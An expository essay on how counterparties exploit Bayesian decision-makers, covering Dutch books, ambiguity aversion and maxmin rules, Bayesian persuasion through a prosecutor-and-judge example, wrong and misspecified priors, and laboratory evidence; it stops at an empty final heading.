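# How counterparties exploit Bayesian agents whose priors are known or wrong

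## Bayesian agents, two ways they can lose, and what ambiguity aversion changes

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker who assigns a probability to everything that might be true, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. She is the standard model of rational belief and choice in economics, and in much of statistics and philosophy. A counterparty is the person or firm that designs what the agent faces, such as a piece of news, a price or a contract. A counterparty who knows her probabilities can predict how she will react to each design and choose accordingly. If the counterparty also knows that her probabilities are mistaken, it can profit from the mistake. But it can often gain at her expense even when she makes no error of reasoning.

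Decision theorists have also studied a more cautious agent, who holds several probability distributions and guards against the worst of them. Her caution can prevent some of the counterparty's gains, though it also has drawbacks.

### Prior, posterior and choice

The agent's probabilities before she sees some evidence are her prior, and her probabilities afterwards are her posterior. Bayes's rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

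P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the rule with a medical test. One person in a hundred has a certain condition. The test comes out positive for 95% of the people who have it and for 5% of those who do not, so a positive result is 19 times more probable for a sick person than for a healthy one. That figure of 19 is the likelihood ratio. Out of 10,000 people, 95 of the 100 sick ones test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 95 in 590 chance of being sick, about 16%. People who forget the prior and treat the likelihood ratio as if it were the final odds arrive at 95% instead, an error that psychologists call base-rate neglect.

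The agent needs stakes to turn probabilities into a choice. Suppose that treatment costs $1,000 and spares a sick patient a loss of $10,000, and that the patient cares only about her average monetary outcome. She should accept treatment whenever her probability of being sick exceeds 10%. Without a test she declines, because a 1% chance of saving $10,000 is worth only $100. After a positive result, treatment is worth $1,610 to her and she accepts, for a net gain of $610. She expects a positive result 5.9% of the time, so the test is worth $36 to her before she takes it.

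Her posterior will be 16% if the test is positive and about 0.05% if it is negative. The average of the two, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is, is exactly 1%, her prior. The same holds for any evidence. Multiplying each posterior P(H | E) by P(E) gives the probability of H and E together, and adding these up over every possible E gives P(H). The intuition, as Liang puts it, is that someone who expects to change her mind in a particular direction should already have changed it. The converse is also true, and matters more to a counterparty. Every spread of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some experiment, so a counterparty who knows the prior and controls the experiment can choose any such spread.

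A Bayesian agent's average posterior equals her prior if the average is calculated with her own probabilities, but it may not if the true ones are used. Suppose a patient believes that 5% of people like her have a condition, when the true figure is 1%. Her posterior will be 50% after a positive test result and 0.3% after a negative one. She expects a positive result 9.5% of the time, which makes her average posterior 5%. Positive results actually occur 5.9% of the time, so her average posterior is 3.2%. An outsider who knows the true frequency can predict that her estimate will fall on average, but she can't.

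The drift towards the truth in this example follows from a general result. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, take a woman, Alice, who gives probability 0.1 to her die being loaded so that it shows a five 20% of the time. If the die is loaded, 80% of throws will show something other than a five, and one such throw lowers her probability that it is loaded to 0.0964. A five raises it to 0.118, and the average over throws of the loaded die is 0.10064, slightly above where she began. They prove that the probability an agent gives to the true hypothesis never falls on average, and they bound the chance of a large fall. If she starts at 10%, the chance that her probability for the truth ever drops below 0.1% is at most one in three, even if somebody else chooses when to stop collecting data. The proof assumes that she knows how probable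 each observation is under each hypothesis, so the bound need not hold if a counterparty can corrupt that knowledge.

### Wrong priors and misspecified models

A correct prior matches the true frequencies. An agent with a correct prior knows how often people in her position are sick, but not whether she is. A wrong prior differs from the true frequencies but gives the truth some probability, so enough honest data would correct it. Even if Alice's prior about her die is wrong, it won't mislead her permanently, because she considers both possibilities and will learn which is true if she keeps throwing the die.

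A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that excludes the truth, so no amount of data can lead the agent to it. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a fair coin and an agent who considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. As she sees more tosses, she becomes certain that the chance is 0.6, the best fit of the four, even though she applies Bayes's rule correctly to every toss. They also point out that the usual proof that beliefs converge relies on the averaging property, which holds under the agent's own probabilities, so the proof does not guarantee convergence when the data come from a process she has ruled out.

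For the counterparty, a wrong prior and a misspecified model differ mainly in how long he can profit from them. Honest evidence corrects a wrong prior, so he does best to trade early or control the evidence, but he may be able to profit from a misspecified model indefinitely.

### Sure losses, harm and extraction

An agent whose probabilities contradict one another can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent gives probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is false. Only one ticket pays out, so she spends $1.02 to receive $1.

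If an agent is coherent, meaning her probabilities obey the axioms, no finite package of bets she accepts can guarantee her a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Every bet she accepts has an expected value of at least zero by her own probabilities. Expected values add up, so the whole package does too, whereas a package that lost money in every case she thinks possible would have a negative expected value. Brian Skyrms later proved a matching result for bets spread over time, which protects an agent who updates by Bayes's rule. An agent who commits in advance to some other rule has no such protection. If the patient with the 1% prior planned to jump to 95% after a positive test, a bookmaker who knew of the plan could take about 4.7 cents from her for every dollar staked, whatever the test showed.

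The theorems cover only losses that a bookmaker can engineer from the agent's probabilities alone. A coherent Bayesian can still be exploited by someone who knows more about the world than she does, or who decides what she can see and buy. This exploitation takes one of two forms. Harm leaves her worse off, by the true probabilities, than if she had never dealt with the counterparty. Extraction leaves her no worse off than without the deal, but the counterparty takes gains she would otherwise have kept.

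A clinic that sells the medical test can do either. If it knows that the patient has the correct prior of 1%, it can charge her the full $36 that the test is worth to her. She is then exactly as well off as if the clinic did not exist, and the clinic has extracted the $35 she would have kept at a price of $1. If her prior is 5% while the truth is still 1%, she values the test at $380 and will pay up to that. The test is still worth $36 by the true frequencies, so a clinic that charges $380 harms her by $344 on average. She is not certain to lose, because if she turns out to be sick and the test detects it, she finishes $8,620 ahead even at that price.

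### Ellsberg's urn and the set of priors

The patient in the last example could be quite unsure whether the right figure is 1% or 5%. With a single prior, she can't act on that doubt and has to average the possibilities and proceed as if she were sure of the average. Many people choose not to reason this way. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described situations in which thoughtful people make deliberate, orderly choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain.

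His best-known example uses two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red, and urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. Preferring urn A for both colours implies that black and red each have a probability below one half in urn B. The two probabilities must sum to one, so no single prior fits. The preference for urn A is an example of ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose value does not depend on probabilities one is unsure of.

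Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1989, explained the choice by giving the agent a set of priors, C. She values an option f at its lowest expected utility over the set,

V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C },

and chooses the option for which this minimum is highest. Here u is her utility and E_P is the average under the prior P. If she takes seriously every composition of urn B from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $40 to her in the worst case, and a bet on urn A is worth $50.

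Their theorem identifies the preferences that this maxmin rule represents. Besides standard requirements such as transitivity, it uses two axioms. Uncertainty aversion means that if she is indifferent between two bets, she likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. If a fair coin decides whether she bets on black or red from urn B, she wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity. Certainty-independence means that mixing two options with the same sure prize does not reverse her ranking of them. The classical independence axiom of expected utility extends this to mixtures with any option, which rules out a preference for hedging.

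Suppose the cautious agent visits the clinic with a set of priors running from 1% to 5%. The test is worth less at lower frequencies, so she values it at $36, its value at 1%. The clinic cannot charge her more than that, which eliminates the $344 harm. But if the true frequency is 5% and the clinic asks $200, she turns down a test that would have left her $180 better off on average.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule for the same set of priors, under which an agent leaves the status quo only if the alternative has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set. She too would refuse the test at $200, since at 1% it is not worth the money. The two rules can lead to different choices when the status quo is itself ambiguous. Suppose she already owns a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from urn B is black, and someone offers her $45 for it. Under the maxmin rule she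 sells, because the ticket is worth $40 in the worst case. Under Bewley's rule she keeps it, because the ticket would be worth $60 if the urn held 60 black balls. A counterparty who can arrange what she starts with can therefore influence her choice under Bewley's rule in a way he can't under the maxmin rule.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) combine the two rules in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. When every prior in the set favours the same option, the agent could defend that choice to anyone. This unanimity rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, and when she has to choose anyway, the maxmin rule completes the ranking by favouring certainty unless there is a compelling case for the uncertain option. They concede that this is extreme and that one might use only part of the set. Ellsberg described milder behaviour, in which people act as if the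 worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting the worst.

A set of priors can also be misspecified. If the true frequency is 0.5%, below anything the cautious patient considers, she will still pay $36 for a test that does her slightly more harm than good, losing $43 on average. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) distinguish ambiguity about which model in a set is right from the fear that all of them are wrong. On their analysis, the maxmin rule does not account for that fear. They propose a more cautious rule that looks for the worst case among all probability distributions, including those outside the set, and adds a penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the set, so that more distant ones count for less.

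### New evidence and a set of priors

An agent with one prior makes the same choices whether she plans at the outset what to do after every possible observation or waits for the evidence and then updates. With a set of priors, the two procedures can lead to different choices, so she has to pick one. She can wait for the evidence, apply Bayes's rule separately to every prior in the set, and then use the maxmin rule on the posteriors. Or she can compare complete plans before any evidence arrives, choose the one with the best worst case, and keep to it.

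A counterparty can exploit the agent who thinks that urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls. He offers her, for $49, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin and a ball from urn B match, with heads matching black and tails matching red. The chance of a match is one half whatever the urn contains, so the ticket is worth $50 to her and she buys it. The counterparty then tosses the coin. If it lands heads, the ticket becomes a bet on black, and after she updates every prior, its worst-case value is $40. If it lands tails, the ticket becomes a bet on red, which is also worth $40 at worst. Either way, the counterparty offers her $41 and she sells, for a certain loss of $8. This doesn't work against a Bayesian with a single prior, because she would value at least one of the two bets at $50 or more and refuse to sell it for $41.

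The agent who fixed her plan at the outset buys the ticket and later refuses to sell it for $41. She avoids the loss, but only if she can commit to refusing even when her updated set of priors favors selling. An agent who updates prior by prior but foresees that she would sell can avoid the loss by not buying, but she then gives up a ticket that would have been a fair bargain had she kept it. An agent who follows Bewley's rule avoids the loss without any plan, because whichever way the toss lands, the ticket is worth $60 under some prior in the set, so she keeps it.

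Ambiguity aversion can therefore protect an agent from harm in one setting and expose her to a sure loss in another, so its value as a defence depends on the case. The test is always to replace the agent's single prior with a set of priors that the counterparty knows, and see whether the counterparty can still exploit her, and how.

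## A prosecutor who knows the judge's correct prior

The clinic in the previous section took the patient's gains by charging for information. A counterparty can do the same without charging, by controlling what the agent finds out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* whether a person can sway the decision of a perfect reasoner who knows that he chose her information for that purpose. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts.

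### The best investigation

The judge and the prosecutor both correctly believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (by assumption, she convicts at exactly 0.5). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but he cannot lie, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

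If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He can do better with an investigation that is only partly informative, which either flags a defendant as guilty or clears him. It should flag every guilty defendant. If it cleared some of them, he could have it flag them instead, which would add convictions and also make a flag stronger evidence of guilt. He then has to choose x, the share of innocent defendants to flag. By Bayes's rule, the judge's posterior after a flag is

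P(guilty | flag) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

This probability is at least 0.5 when 0.7x is no more than 0.3, or x is no more than 3/7. Flagging more innocent people produces more convictions until x passes 3/7, at which point a flag no longer persuades the judge and she convicts nobody. The prosecutor therefore sets x at 3/7, which is also the limit, discussed later, on an opponent who supplies evidence one piece at a time.

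Out of 100 defendants, this investigation flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that 70 are innocent. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but she can't improve on her verdicts, because a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as not and a cleared one is certainly innocent.

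Without the investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants and is right about 70. With it, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones and acquits the other 40, so she is again right about 70. She minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so the investigation leaves her no better or worse off. A full investigation would have let her judge all 100 correctly. The prosecutor thus extracts the whole value of the information without harming her.

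The prosecutor cannot harm the judge with any investigation, however slanted. She can always ignore the report and acquit everyone, and because her prior is correct, she convicts only when convicting is at least as good as acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

The prosecutor's gain depends on how far the judge's prior is below her threshold for convicting. If the prior is p and the threshold is a higher probability t, he can obtain a conviction rate of p/t. With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 90%, he could flag only one innocent defendant in 21, and the judge would convict a third of all defendants. With a threshold of 31%, she would convict 97% of them.

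### The concave closure

To solve such problems in general, Kamenica and Gentzkow choose the judge's posteriors first and work out the investigation afterwards. They can do so because, as the previous section noted, some investigation will produce any spread of posteriors that averages to her prior. Suppose the prosecutor wants her to hold a posterior m with probability q(m). He can achieve this with an investigation that produces a report for each such posterior, with probability

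P(report m | state) = m(state) × q(m) / prior(state),

where the state is guilt or innocence and m(state) is the probability that the posterior m gives to it. In the example, he wants a posterior probability of guilt of 0.5 with probability 0.6, and of zero with probability 0.4. These average to 0.3, as they must. The formula tells him to flag the guilty with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and the innocent with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

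To find the best spread of posteriors, let v(m) be the prosecutor's payoff when the judge's probability of guilt is m. It is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. If he splits her beliefs between two posteriors, his expected payoff is the weighted average of v at those two points. On a graph of v, this average lies on the straight line between the points, directly above the prior. His best payoff is the greatest height that any such line reaches above the prior. Doing this for every possible prior traces out the concave closure of v, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below v. In the example it is

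V(m) = 2m for m up to 0.5, and V(m) = 1 above that.

At the prior of 0.3, the concave closure of the prosecutor's payoff equals 0.6, the conviction rate found above. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used the same construction to study repeated games in which one player knows more than the other.

A sender, the general term for the person in the prosecutor's position, gains from persuasion if V is higher than v at the prior. The sender does best to reveal nothing if v is concave and everything if v is convex. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobby funds a study to influence a politician who wants to choose the socially best policy. The lobby's favourite policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme. If the socially best policy has more than half the weight, the lobby should fund a fully revealing study, and the politician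 gets the full benefit of it. If it has less than half, the lobby should fund no study. A slanted study never beats both alternatives in this example, although industry-funded studies often do seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may be because the audience is not fully rational, the lobby can distort results afterwards, or real payoffs differ from those in the example.

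Sellers can extract value in the same way as the prosecutor. Suppose a car's value to a customer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and she can get 0.7 by spending her money elsewhere. The car is worth 0.5 to her on average, so without a test drive she doesn't buy. If a test drive revealed the car's exact value, she would buy 30% of the time. The dealer does better with a test drive that reveals only whether the value is above 0.4. If it is, she expects a value of 0.7, which is just enough for her to buy, so she buys 60% of the time. Turning away the customers with lower values makes the rest willing to buy, but on average those who buy are no better off than if they had never visited the showroom.

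### Honest reporting and control of the evidence

The prosecutor benefits from being unable to lie. If he could report whatever he liked, he would flag every defendant. The judge would then ignore him and acquit everyone, so the conviction rate would be zero instead of 60%. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Public registers of clinical trials constrain drug companies similarly, because a company has to register a trial's design before it enrols patients.

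A weaker form of commitment is enough if the prosecutor can't forge evidence. Suppose the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ordered, but the prosecutor sees the result first and may withhold it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome stays the same, because if the prosecutor says nothing, the judge can infer that the result cleared the defendant.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) goes further and lets the sender gather evidence in secret. He runs some number of tests, which the receiver doesn't know, and shows her only the results he likes. She allows for this, and he can still do as well as with full commitment. The prosecutor can use this method by making each test stricter. Suppose that after each test he has an even chance of having the resources for another. If each test flags every guilty defendant and 3/11 of the innocent ones, and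 he reports a flag whenever he gets at least one, he ends up flagging 3/7 of the innocent, as before. A flag would be strong evidence of guilt if he had run only one test, but the judge discounts it because she knows he may have run several.

Their proof requires that the sender can always run at least one test, and that the receiver can respond to unexpected evidence in a way that leaves the sender no better off than the outcomes he is aiming for. The judge can do this by acquitting. Arieli and Stewart also review models in which the sender's messages are unverifiable, where he usually gets less than he would with full commitment.

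The prosecutor also has to control what the judge learns. After a flag, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so even a little extra evidence is valuable to her. Suppose she can check alibis, and a check exonerates one in ten flagged innocent defendants. An independent source of this kind helps her only if the prosecutor has not allowed for it. If he has not, she acquits three more innocent people for every 100 defendants, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. If he foresees the check, he can flag about 33 innocent defendants instead of 30. Her check then exonerates about three of them, she still convicts 60 people, and her accuracy stays at 70%.

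### A sender who does not know the prior

The 3/7 investigation works only if the prosecutor knows the judge's prior precisely. If her prior were 0.29, a flag would raise it to 0.488 and she would acquit everyone. Courts often assign judges at random, so a prosecutor may have to collect evidence before he knows who will hear the case. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a sender who considers a set of priors the receiver might hold and picks the investigation with the best worst-case result across them. Here the counterparty follows the maxmin rule from the previous section.

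If the only question is guilt or innocence, the lowest prior of guilt the judge might hold is the worst case for the prosecutor whatever he does, so he designs the investigation for that prior. Suppose he thinks her prior could be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. To persuade a judge at 0.2, he can flag at most a quarter of innocent defendants. A judge whose prior is 0.3 then convicts 47.5% of defendants, instead of the 60% she would convict if he knew her prior, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 82.5%. If he had no idea of her prior, he could do no better than flag only the guilty, and she would get every verdict right.

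The sender's ignorance of the receiver's prior doesn't always help her when there are more than two possible states. In an example of Kosterina's, the state is 0, 1 or 2, which can be read as grades of guilt, and the receiver convicts if the average grade she expects is at least 1.6. The sender believes her prior is split evenly, either between grades 1 and 2 or between grades 0 and 2. His best signal among those that would persuade her under either prior flags everyone of grade 2, two thirds of those of grade 1 and a quarter of those of grade 0. A sender who shared her prior and knew it would flag the more culpable first and would typically not flag the least culpable, but one who doesn't know it hedges and may flag some people who are completely innocent.

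As the prosecutor becomes less certain of the judge's prior, he flags more grades of defendant but flags each of them less often. The first effect hurts the judge and the second helps her, and either can be larger. Suppose that half of all defendants are fully guilty, a quarter are borderline and a quarter are innocent. The judge gains 0.4 by convicting a guilty defendant, and loses 0.6 by convicting a borderline one and 1.6 by convicting an innocent one. The prosecutor instead thinks that innocent defendants are about one and a half times as common as borderline ones. At one level of uncertainty about her prior, his best plan is to flag all of the guilty, 78% of the borderline and none of the innocent. If he becomes slightly less certain, it can be better for him to flag 49% of the borderline and 18% of the innocent, which reduces her average gain from 0.083 to 0.052. The prosecutor loses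 too, because more uncertainty about her prior always hurts him.

The judge is still better off here than she would be without an investigation, so she is not harmed in the sense used in the previous section. Kosterina also proves that the receiver always prefers a sender who is ignorant of her prior to one who knows it exactly. Kosterina suggests that courts could delay telling prosecutors which judge will hear a case, or assign them judges they have not worked with.

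A sender who doesn't know the receivers' prior may be able to learn it if he deals with many of them. In *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2025), he faces a series of receivers who all hold the same correct prior, and infers it from what they do. For example, to test whether the prior is at least 0.25, the prosecutor can flag a third of innocent defendants, which would leave a judge with exactly that prior undecided. If the judge convicts after a flag, her prior is at least 0.25, and if she acquits, it is lower. With well-chosen tests, each such decision halves the range of possible priors, so ten decisions narrow it about a thousandfold.

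Li and Lin measure the sender's regret, the total payoff he loses over T periods by having to learn the prior instead of knowing it from the start. With their method, regret grows only in proportion to log T, while estimating the prior from how often each state occurs makes it grow at least in proportion to the square root of T. When the receiver has only two actions, as the judge does, the sender can reduce regret to the order of log log T, which barely grows. Flagging too many innocent people gets him no convictions, while flagging slightly too few loses him only a few, so he approaches the limit from below in small steps and makes the steps much smaller each time he overshoots.

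This method assumes each judge cares only about the case in front of her. A judge who expected to meet the same prosecutor again could acquit after a persuasive flag to make him underestimate her prior, so that he would give her better evidence in later cases. Li and Lin leave open whether a sender can still learn the prior from someone who does this.

### A laboratory test

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the theory on 384 students at New York University. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, so the receiver's prior for red was one third. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, so she should have guessed red when her posterior reached one half. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The students played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the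 last ten.

Before the draw, the sender announced a plan for how often he would send each message for each colour. The experimenters varied how firmly the plan bound him. The message came from the announced plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group, and otherwise from a revised plan that he chose privately after seeing the ball. In half of the groups he could misreport the colour, while in the others he could only tell the truth or send a blank message.

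If the plan is fully binding and the sender can misreport, theory predicts that he will always report a red ball as red and report a blue ball as red half the time. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the senders' messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make from those messages. The correlation is 1 if the Bayesian would always guess correctly and 0 if the messages are useless.

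| Chance that the announced plan applies | Can misreport: theory | Can misreport: observed | Can only withhold: theory | Can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With commitment, senders who could misreport became more informative, and those who could only withhold information became less so. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but their sizes did not match the prediction. Under full commitment, the two kinds of sender should have been equally informative, but those who could misreport told the receivers far less than the others did.

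The main reason seems to be that some senders didn't understand what commitment could do for them, which Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. Among senders who could misreport and whose plan applied 80% of the time, 46% of the observed strategies were close to the theory. In another 30%, the sender reported red whatever the colour, both in the announced plan and in the revision. That makes sense in a private revision, but the receiver learns nothing from such a plan when it is announced, and she can then earn $1.33 on average by always guessing blue. When senders could only withhold information, commitment blindness made them too informative, because a sender without commitment does best to reveal a red ball whenever he has one.

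The receivers trusted the sender's plan more when he was less likely to revise it, but they were not perfect Bayesians. Most guessed red once the evidence passed some threshold, though the threshold varied from person to person and was not always one half. A sender who leaves his audience exactly undecided, as the theory recommends, therefore fails to persuade many of them. Given how these receivers behaved, a sender with full commitment who could misreport would have earned the most by reporting about 37% of blue balls as red, instead of half. This strategy would still have withheld some information, but the receivers would have kept part of the information's value.

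### Departures from Bayes's rule

People who do not update by Bayes's rule can be easier or harder to exploit than those who do, depending on whether they overreact or underreact to evidence. Suppose the judge has the correct prior of 0.3 but moves twice as far from it as the evidence warrants. She then convicts on evidence that justifies a probability of guilt of only 0.4. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor can flag all 30 who are guilty and 45 of the 70 who are innocent, and she convicts all 75. She judges only 55 of the 100 correctly, fewer than the 70 she would get right without any investigation. If she moved only half as far as she should, she would need evidence that justified a probability of 0.7. The prosecutor could then flag only 13 innocent defendants, and her accuracy would be 87%, much better than that of a judge who followed Bayes's rule.

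Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, prove a general result of this kind for a counterparty who offers bets instead of choosing the evidence. The agent starts with the correct prior and sees some evidence in private. The counterparty knows how she updates but not what she saw. If she overreacts to some piece of evidence, he can make her expected loss as large as he likes. If she underreacts to all of it, he can't make her lose on average at all. (They assume that no correct posterior is an average of the others, which is always true when there are only two.)

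Suppose the evidence is the prosecutor's original investigation, which justifies a probability of 0.5 after a flag and zero otherwise. An agent who overreacts might jump to 0.7 after a flag. The counterparty offers her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the defendant is guilty. The evidence makes the ticket worth at most 50 cents, but after a flag she values it at 70, so she buys it and loses ten cents on average. He can multiply the stakes without changing her decision, so nothing in the model limits her loss.

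An agent who underreacts might move only to 0.4 after a flag and to 0.1 after a clearance. If he offers her the ticket for five cents, she wrongly buys it after a clearance, when it is worthless. But she also buys it after a flag, when it is worth 50 cents, so she gains 25 cents on average. The same is true of any bet he could offer her. Her mistaken posterior lies between her prior and the correct posterior, so a bet that wrongly attracts her after one result must also be attractive at the prior. Its average value is therefore positive, and her gains after other results outweigh the loss.

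This protection depends on the counterparty not knowing what evidence the judge saw. In the previous section's Dutch books, the bookmaker can observe the evidence himself and trade both before and after it arrives, so he can profit from underreaction as well. Underreaction also leads to errors when nobody is trying to exploit the judge. If honest evidence justified moving from her prior of 0.3 to 0.6, a judge who moved half as far as she should would reach only 0.45, and would acquit people she ought to convict.

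Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that underreaction may be so common partly because it is relatively safe. People mostly underreact in experiments that state the prior and the evidence plainly, but professional forecasters, households and investors tend to overreact to news, which leaves them open to this kind of exploitation. Confirmation bias also exposes someone to it if it leads her to misread evidence against her view as evidence for it. A wrong prior can expose even an agent who applies Bayes's rule perfectly, because with two states and two possible results, her posterior after one of the results is always further from the true prior than it should be.

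## A judge whose prior is wrong

The prosecutor in the previous section could not harm the judge, because she was right to believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. Suppose she still believes this but the true figure is 10%, perhaps because she has moved to a court where the police bring weaker cases. The prosecutor runs the same investigation, which flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones.

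Of 100 defendants, 10 are now guilty and 90 are innocent. The investigation flags all 10 guilty defendants and about 39 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 49 because she thinks a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, but only about one in five is guilty. She is right about the 10 guilty defendants and the 51 innocent ones whom the investigation clears, or 61 in total. Without the investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and been right about 90, so the investigation leaves her with 29 fewer correct verdicts per 100 defendants.

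Let q be the true rate of guilt and x the share of innocent defendants that the investigation flags. A judge who follows the flags is wrong only about the flagged innocents, so her accuracy is 1 − (1 − q)x. If she always acquits, it is 1 − q. The investigation therefore costs her

harm = (1 − q)x − q,

which is positive whenever x exceeds q/(1 − q), the true odds of guilt. The prosecutor sets x equal to the odds in her prior, 0.3/0.7, so she loses if she overestimates guilt and gains if she underestimates it. If 40% of defendants were really guilty, the same investigation would raise her accuracy from 60% to 74%. In the other direction, the harm can be nearly total. A judge who believes that 49% are guilty when only 1% are would go from 99% accuracy to about 5%.

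The prosecutor doesn't have to know that the judge's prior is wrong. His best investigation depends only on her prior, so he would choose the same one if he shared her mistake. But the judge may discover the mistake from how many defendants are flagged. She expects the investigation to flag 60 in every 100, and it flags about 49. Over a few hundred cases, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and she could use it to work out the true rate of guilt without learning who was guilty. A prosecutor who wants to keep exploiting a wrong prior therefore prefers judges who see few of his cases or don't count the flags.

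### How disagreement helps the sender

Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara analysed persuasion between people with different priors in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016). If both sides understand the investigation, they agree on the likelihood ratio of every result and differ only in where they start. One side's posterior therefore fixes the other's:

his posterior odds = her posterior odds × (his prior odds / her prior odds).

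After a flag, the judge puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 1. If the prosecutor knows the true rate, his prior odds are 1 to 9 and hers are 3 to 7, so his posterior odds are 7 to 27, a probability of about 21%. With more than two states, he multiplies her posterior probability of each state by the ratio of his prior to hers, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Galperti's *Hide or Surprise?* (2015) reports Alonso and Câmara's finding that disagreement between sender and receiver gives the sender more opportunities to gain, because he considers some of the receiver's possible posteriors more likely than she does. Disagreement does not let him produce any new distribution of posteriors, since hers must still average to her prior under her own beliefs.

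Suppose guilt comes in grades 0, 1 and 2, and the judge's sentence in years equals the grade she expects on average. The prosecutor wants long sentences. If the two shared a correct prior, the evidence he produced would not change the average sentence. But suppose she thinks the three grades are equally common when the true shares are 50%, 10% and 40%. With no evidence, she gives everyone one year. Full disclosure would lower the average to 0.9 years, because she overestimates the average grade. He does better by revealing only whether a defendant is grade 2. She then gives two years to the 40% who are and half a year to everyone else, for an average of 1.1. That half-year is too long on average, because she thinks half of the second group are grade 1 when only a sixth are.

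With three or more states, a sender can almost always find a question like this if the receiver's action rises smoothly with an average. The answer that raises her estimate must come up more often than she expects. Such a question exists unless the ratio of the true share to her prior is constant across the grades or falls in a straight line as the grade rises, and nearly any small change in either prior would break those patterns. The ratios in the example, 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2, fit neither. With only two states, the ratios always lie on a straight line, so whether the sender can gain depends on the direction of her mistake. If she overestimates guilt and sentences in proportion to its probability, evidence shortens her sentences on average, so the prosecutor stays silent. He could still exploit the same mistake in the main example because a verdict, unlike a sentence, jumps from acquittal to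 conviction at a threshold.

Galperti studies a receiver whose model is misspecified because it rules out things that are possible. A lawyer sues for damages that may be $0, $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, with true probabilities of 35%, 40%, 15% and 10%. The judge tries to award the actual amount but believes that only $0 and $2,000 are possible, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The lawyer can produce evidence that arises whenever the damage is $1,000 and, very rarely, when it is $2,000. The judge considers $1,000 impossible, so on seeing this evidence she is certain that the damage is $2,000.

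The lawyer can also disprove the judge's theory openly, which forces her to adopt a new one, and Galperti assumes she adopts the lawyer's prior. If the lawyer always hides the unexpected amounts, the average award is at most $1,600, and if he never hides them, it is at most $1,500. He can get it arbitrarily close to $1,800 by hiding most of the $1,000 cases and mixing the rest with the $3,000 ones, although the true average damage is $1,000. The judge still awards the right amount more often than she would with no evidence, in about 45% of cases instead of 35%, so she isn't harmed by her own measure, but her mistake makes the defendants overpay on average.

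### Treating related facts as unrelated

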